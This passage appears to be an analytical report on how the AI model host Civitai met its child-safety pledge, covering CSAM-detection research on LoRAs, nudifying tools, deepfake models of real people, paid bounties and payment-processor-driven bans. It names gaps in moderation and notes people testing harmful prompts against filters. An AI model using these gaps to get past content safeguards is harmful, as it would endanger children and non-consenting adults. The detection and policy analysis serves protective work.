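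Britain has moved to make direct testing possible. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson tabled amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill to create a "technology testing defence" for people who test AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes them. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, but not all of it took effect that day. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. In July, Africa and colleagues at the government's institute were still working only with harmless substitutes. A British defence would not protect a company in Idaho from prosecution in the United States.

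### Asking the uploader

Thorn disagreed that Civitai had to wait for an automated test. In July 2024, Portnoff suggested that Civitai use the tags on its models, citing Wei and colleagues' finding that "Deepfakes" and "NSFW content" tags tended to occur together. The correlation was weak (0.17), and neither tag is about children. Civitai replied that metadata alone was insufficient but could be a useful additional source.

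Later evidence supports Civitai on this point. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform, which they don't name. Only 21% had detailed training records. For another 45%, the records covered little more than the base model, training length and a single trigger word. Uploaders also control these descriptions, so someone hiding an abusive model can write whatever they like.

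Portnoff also suggested asking developers how they had cleaned their training data, and refusing a model if the answers were vague or appeared false. Under a related promise in the pledge, companies "endeavor" to provide a child safety section describing what a model's developer has done to prevent abuse. Civitai's model pages have a details section that uploaders fill in, but it had no child safety part in July 2024, and Portnoff and Simpson still listed this as missing in the annual report. Metaphysic reported that all its models had a child safety section.

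Civitai said it was considering requiring uploaders to confirm that they had cleaned their training data. It worried that this would burden honest users, and that publishing the answers would guide people to the models without safeguards. The second concern is reasonable if Civitai hosts every model regardless of the answers. Portnoff's solution was to use the answers to decide whether to host a model, so that the site would have no unsafe models to reveal. Some offenders would lie, but the questions would still make careless developers think about their data, and a false answer would give Civitai a clear reason to ban the account. This safeguard requires neither special hardware nor illegal images, so Civitai has less excuse for lacking it than for lacking the automated test.

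### Testing a model without making pictures

Civitai's claim that no automated method existed was fair at the time. In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues published a method called Gaussian probing that avoids the legal problem. Image generators of this type turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The researchers attach a LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise without a prompt, and record the activity in selected internal layers at each step. They never convert the result into an image. They average the recordings over all the steps and many noise samples to get a profile of how the LoRA changes the model, then train a simple classifier to distinguish the profiles of abusive LoRAs from those of others.

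The researchers tested the classifier on 126 LoRAs specialized for CSAM, which remained with organizations authorized to hold them, and about 1,000 others from Civitai. The classifier identified all 126. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless LoRAs for two Stable Diffusion models and about 4% for FLUX, a newer base model. For FLUX, the researchers could use only 4 noise samples instead of 512. The classifier also flagged a few percent of the LoRAs trained on adult pornography, some of which may have been trained on CSAM. At 400 uploads a day, a false-alarm rate of 4% would give reviewers 16 models to examine, which even a small company could manage.

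WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release, reports that the method is 100 percent accurate. The paper describes the results only as evidence that the groups can be separated under the conditions tested. Only 18 of the abusive LoRAs were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A method that missed 15 percent of such LoRAs would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding all 18.

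Africa and colleagues went further by not running the model at all. A LoRA works by adding an update to the base model's weights, and they extracted the direction in which each layer's update pushes the output most strongly. A classifier using these directions distinguished between LoRAs trained on faces of children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs that had nothing to do with age. But the researchers did not test it on LoRAs that combine children with sexual content, which are the ones a host would need to find.

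Either method could help Civitai find purpose-built LoRAs before it hosts them. Neither would close the gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because both examine only what a LoRA adds to the base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues also leave open whether their approach can detect abilities that appear only when a user combines several LoRAs.

Suriyakumar and colleagues write that organizations may begin using Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn, but do not name any. They also write that Civitai must still rely on notifications from users or outsiders to discover harmful models. They cite a Civitai post from 2024, so this could be out of date, but three of them work at Thorn, which had been Civitai's partner in detecting CSAM since at least November 2025. Civitai was therefore probably still not testing models before offering them for download in April 2026, two years after signing the pledge.

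## Nudifying tools and models of real people

The pledge is about children, but much of the criticism of Civitai concerns sexual images of real adults, mostly women, made without their consent. The pledge's passage on harmful tools is relevant to both, because Civitai promised to remove services that "nudify" pictures of children, and a tool that works on photographs of adults may also work on photographs of children.

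Thorn objects even to nudifying tools that nobody markets for use on children. In the first progress report, Portnoff wrote that people can use these tools on children however the makers advertise them, and that some already do. Portnoff cited a child psychiatrist in Charlotte, North Carolina, who was sentenced in 2023 to 40 years in prison for sexually exploiting a minor and using AI to make CSAM.

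The argument covers tools that work on anyone's picture, but it is much weaker for a model that reproduces one adult actress. Although such a model can seriously harm her, nobody built it to abuse children, and Civitai did not break the pledge merely by hosting it. The pledge does mention models that offenders build to target particular children, and Civitai must remove those whatever its policy on celebrities.

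### The rule on nudifying tools

In July 2024 Civitai prohibited only models and workflows (saved sequences of image-processing steps) that were advertised as nudifying "real images" of "real people". Whether a tool could stay therefore depended on how its uploader described it. Portnoff said Civitai could close this gap by either banning nudifying tools in general or finding another way to keep people from using them on pictures of children.

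Civitai chose the ban, and by the third report, which ran to January 2025, its rules prohibited any tool designed to undress people "in any context", whether or not the people were real. To enforce the rule, moderators searched by hand from time to time for suspicious titles and descriptions, so they were still mostly finding tools that were openly labeled. Portnoff asked for automated detection. In the annual report, Portnoff and Simpson wrote that Civitai still lacked a process to "consistently detect and remove" the tools people use on pictures of children, though they didn't insist on automation.

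Civitai reported removing 4 nudifying tools between April 2024 and January 2025, and a total of 19 by April 2025, so it removed 15 of them in the last three months. Its moderators may have searched more often, or there may have been more to find; Civitai didn't say how many searches they ran. Over the same year, it reported removing 258 models built to produce AI-generated CSAM, more than thirteen times as many. Such models probably didn't outnumber nudifying tools by that much. A likelier explanation is that Civitai had a daily automated search for copies of known CSAM models and nothing similar for nudifying tools.

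Portnoff and Simpson found no gap at Invoke, which told them it couldn't distinguish a model built for nudifying from one that was only capable of it. Invoke doesn't see the advertising text that would reveal a model's purpose, but Civitai does. Civitai already ran automated scans of titles and descriptions for signs of minors, so extending them to nudifying tools should not have been hard. No text scan, however, can catch a tool whose uploader describes it vaguely. By November 2025, according to *From Regex to Real-Time*, Civitai was scanning all model descriptions as part of its general moderation. That may have narrowed the gap, although the post doesn't mention nudifying.

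Civitai also told Thorn that its ban on sexual pictures of real people, its prompt filters and its membranes stopped a significant share of nudifying. This is plausible for images generated on the site, because Civitai's generator did not accept uploaded pictures in 2024 and so could not undress a photograph directly. But none of these safeguards affects downloaded tools.

### Studies of deepfake models and paid requests

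The earliest large study, by Wei and colleagues, covered about 87,000 models and 2 million images. Its data came from late 2023, so it describes Civitai before the pledge. According to a summary in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), people who posted abusive content often became more prominent on the site as a result. Two later studies looked more closely at deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of identifiable people).

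The larger study is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute. It collected the public details of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. There were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads. Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 models.

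The team also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that about 2,080 were for making deepfakes, 96% of them of women. Nearly 1,900 of the deepfake models were on Civitai, where they made up 11% of the sampled Stable Diffusion models and 35% of the sampled Flux models.

The researchers generated no images, so they could only infer a sexual purpose from the text. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only about 0.1% "nsfw". These tags probably understate the sexual use, because uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models of them, so a model could stay on the site if its sample images were not sexual.

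Civitai's bounty system lets a user offer credits, called Buzz, to whoever best fulfils a request. Ghosh and colleagues gathered 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and classified them using Civitai's content ratings, a language model and a human reviewer. They found 323 requests (7%) for likenesses of real people, 289 of women and 31 of men. Only 24 of the 323 were adult requests, but the true number may be higher because the team checked bounties with adult images for deepfakes by title and description alone.

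Recorded payments for all the bounties came to about $27,000, or roughly $6 each, though some users apparently paid more in private. The products may matter more than these small sums, since 62% of the bounties asked for a LoRA, which anyone who obtains it can use repeatedly.

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, partway through the study. Such requests continued, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. They did not compare the number of requests before and after the ban, so the ban may still have reduced them. Civitai also displayed a notice on some of these bounties saying it allowed only work-safe images of real people. The notice appeared on 86% of the work-safe requests but only 58% of the adult ones, which broke that rule.

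These findings concern adults. Ghosh and colleagues had no category for the age of the person in a request, so their results can't show whether any requests involved minors. Hawkins and colleagues reported finding no models designed to produce photorealistic minors, and concluded that Civitai appeared to enforce its rule against such models well. This counts in Civitai's favour, because a careless host would probably have had some in plain view.

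This evidence is limited, though, because Hawkins and colleagues read the labels on models, and a person who builds a model to abuse children is unlikely to label it honestly. Their conclusion also isn't fully independent, since they supported it with figures that Civitai had given Thorn. Civitai's removals show that such models did reach the site.

### The May 2025 ban

Civitai began tightening its restrictions on models of real people in the spring of 2025. 404 Media reported that, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped creators from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find. These concessions did not satisfy its card processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor was about to leave. It left on 22 May, a day earlier than expected.

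Civitai's announcement of the ban has the same date. Its *Policy Update* (2025) extended the ban to every model or image of a real person, "regardless of context or rating". This included fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be completed within the week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. The announcement doesn't mention children, Thorn or the pledge.

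In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Emanuel Maiberg (2025) of 404 Media judged that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a while. 404 Media had been covering this trade since 2023. Civitai never allowed users to make or share such pictures on its site, Maiberg wrote, but people downloaded models of actresses, streamers and private individuals and made the pictures elsewhere. After the announcement, Maiberg watched users of a Telegram channel urge each other to save the models, then complain that many were already gone. A member of a group trying to archive Civitai said that thousands of models could not be backed up.

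404 Media later found 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where members of the archiving effort had reuploaded them. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about seven times as many celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024.

404 Media (2025) reported that other models went to Tensor.Art, a similar site to which many of Civitai's users and model makers moved. In July 2025 Tensor.Art imposed its own "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models. The ban removed the models from the site where most people had found them but didn't destroy them, and each new host has had to decide whether to keep them.

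The ban is hard to enforce. Civitai says it now has software to detect celebrities and other people of interest, but Maiberg pointed out that automated systems can't recognize a private person whose face is in no database. They can't recognize most children for the same reason, so the ban does little to help Civitai find models of real children, though it gives clear grounds to remove them.

### Changes since the ban

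Stability AI, which had also signed the pledge, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. In response, Civitai said in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its on-site generator.

In October, Civitai (2025) stopped users from making adult images with the free credits they earn through activity on the site. It made the change when it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate safe-for-work site that took credit cards. Its reasons included meeting payment processors' requirements and deterring "bad actors who rely on free resources to test harmful content" against its filters. The change could help protect children as well as adults, since people who have to pay are likely to make fewer attempts and may be easier to trace. Users could still train LoRAs with free credits because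 Civitai classed training as safe for work.

Civitai promised in the same post that its main site would remain "freedom-first" and that this "won't change", but it apparently did change six months later. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 Civitai made its main address safe for work and moved all mature content to a second site, largely because of pressure from payment processors. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, a copy of the company's release notes, also mentions the second site.

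### Why Civitai changed its rules

The pledge best explains the wider ban on nudifying tools. In the first progress report, Portnoff suggested a general ban as one of two ways to close the gap, and Civitai had adopted it by the third report. Pressure from payment processors is a weaker explanation. Civitai later said they gave it an ultimatum in January 2025, the last month the third report covers, but they were demanding that it remove all adult content. Civitai refused, and banning nudifying tools would not have met the demand.

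The cause of the August 2024 ban on bounties for real people is less clear. The pledge didn't require it, and the Take It Down Act was nine months away. Within two weeks of the ban, Civitai's *Paddle* (2024) announced a new payment provider, but presented the switch as a way to make paying easier. The timing suggests a possible link between the ban and the switch but doesn't establish one.

Payment companies were the main cause of the May 2025 ban. Civitai said so, and the payment companies set the one-week deadline. The laws Civitai cited don't explain how far the ban went. Maiberg describes the Take It Down Act as dealing with nonconsensual sexual images, and Hawkins and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as requiring companies to mark synthetic media. Neither law would make a host delete a harmless picture of Harrison Ford. Further evidence is that Tensor.Art, which hadn't signed the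 pledge, restricted similar content two months later under the same pressure.

404 Media counts its own reporting among the pressures on Civitai. It has an interest in that claim, but there is some evidence for it. Civitai introduced its filter on celebrities' names on the day 404 Media published its OctoML investigation. 404 Media's later stories about models of real people had no immediate effect, and Civitai kept hosting such models for well over a year. The coverage may have worked indirectly. 404 Media had reported that Stripe was processing Civitai's payments although Stripe's rules excluded adult content, and payment companies tend to notice such reports. New laws may also have made payment companies more cautious. Their public statements about Civitai don't establish whether the coverage or the laws influenced them.

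Civitai's complaint about these companies is partly reasonable. By its account, they wanted it to remove all adult content, including legal content, rather than moderate it better. Civitai refused and lost customers as a result. The number of users buying credits fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. It had also banned nudifying tools and real-person bounties before it lost card payments. But those bans left tens of thousands of models of real people available for download, and Civitai removed them only when keeping them threatened its business. It called the removal a frustrating concession and said it hoped to bring back models whose subjects had consented.

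Payment companies may now have less influence over Civitai's mature site, the part of Civitai that carries the most risk. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, says the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency. If so, no card company can threaten to cut it off, and its rules depend more on the law, the press and the pledge.
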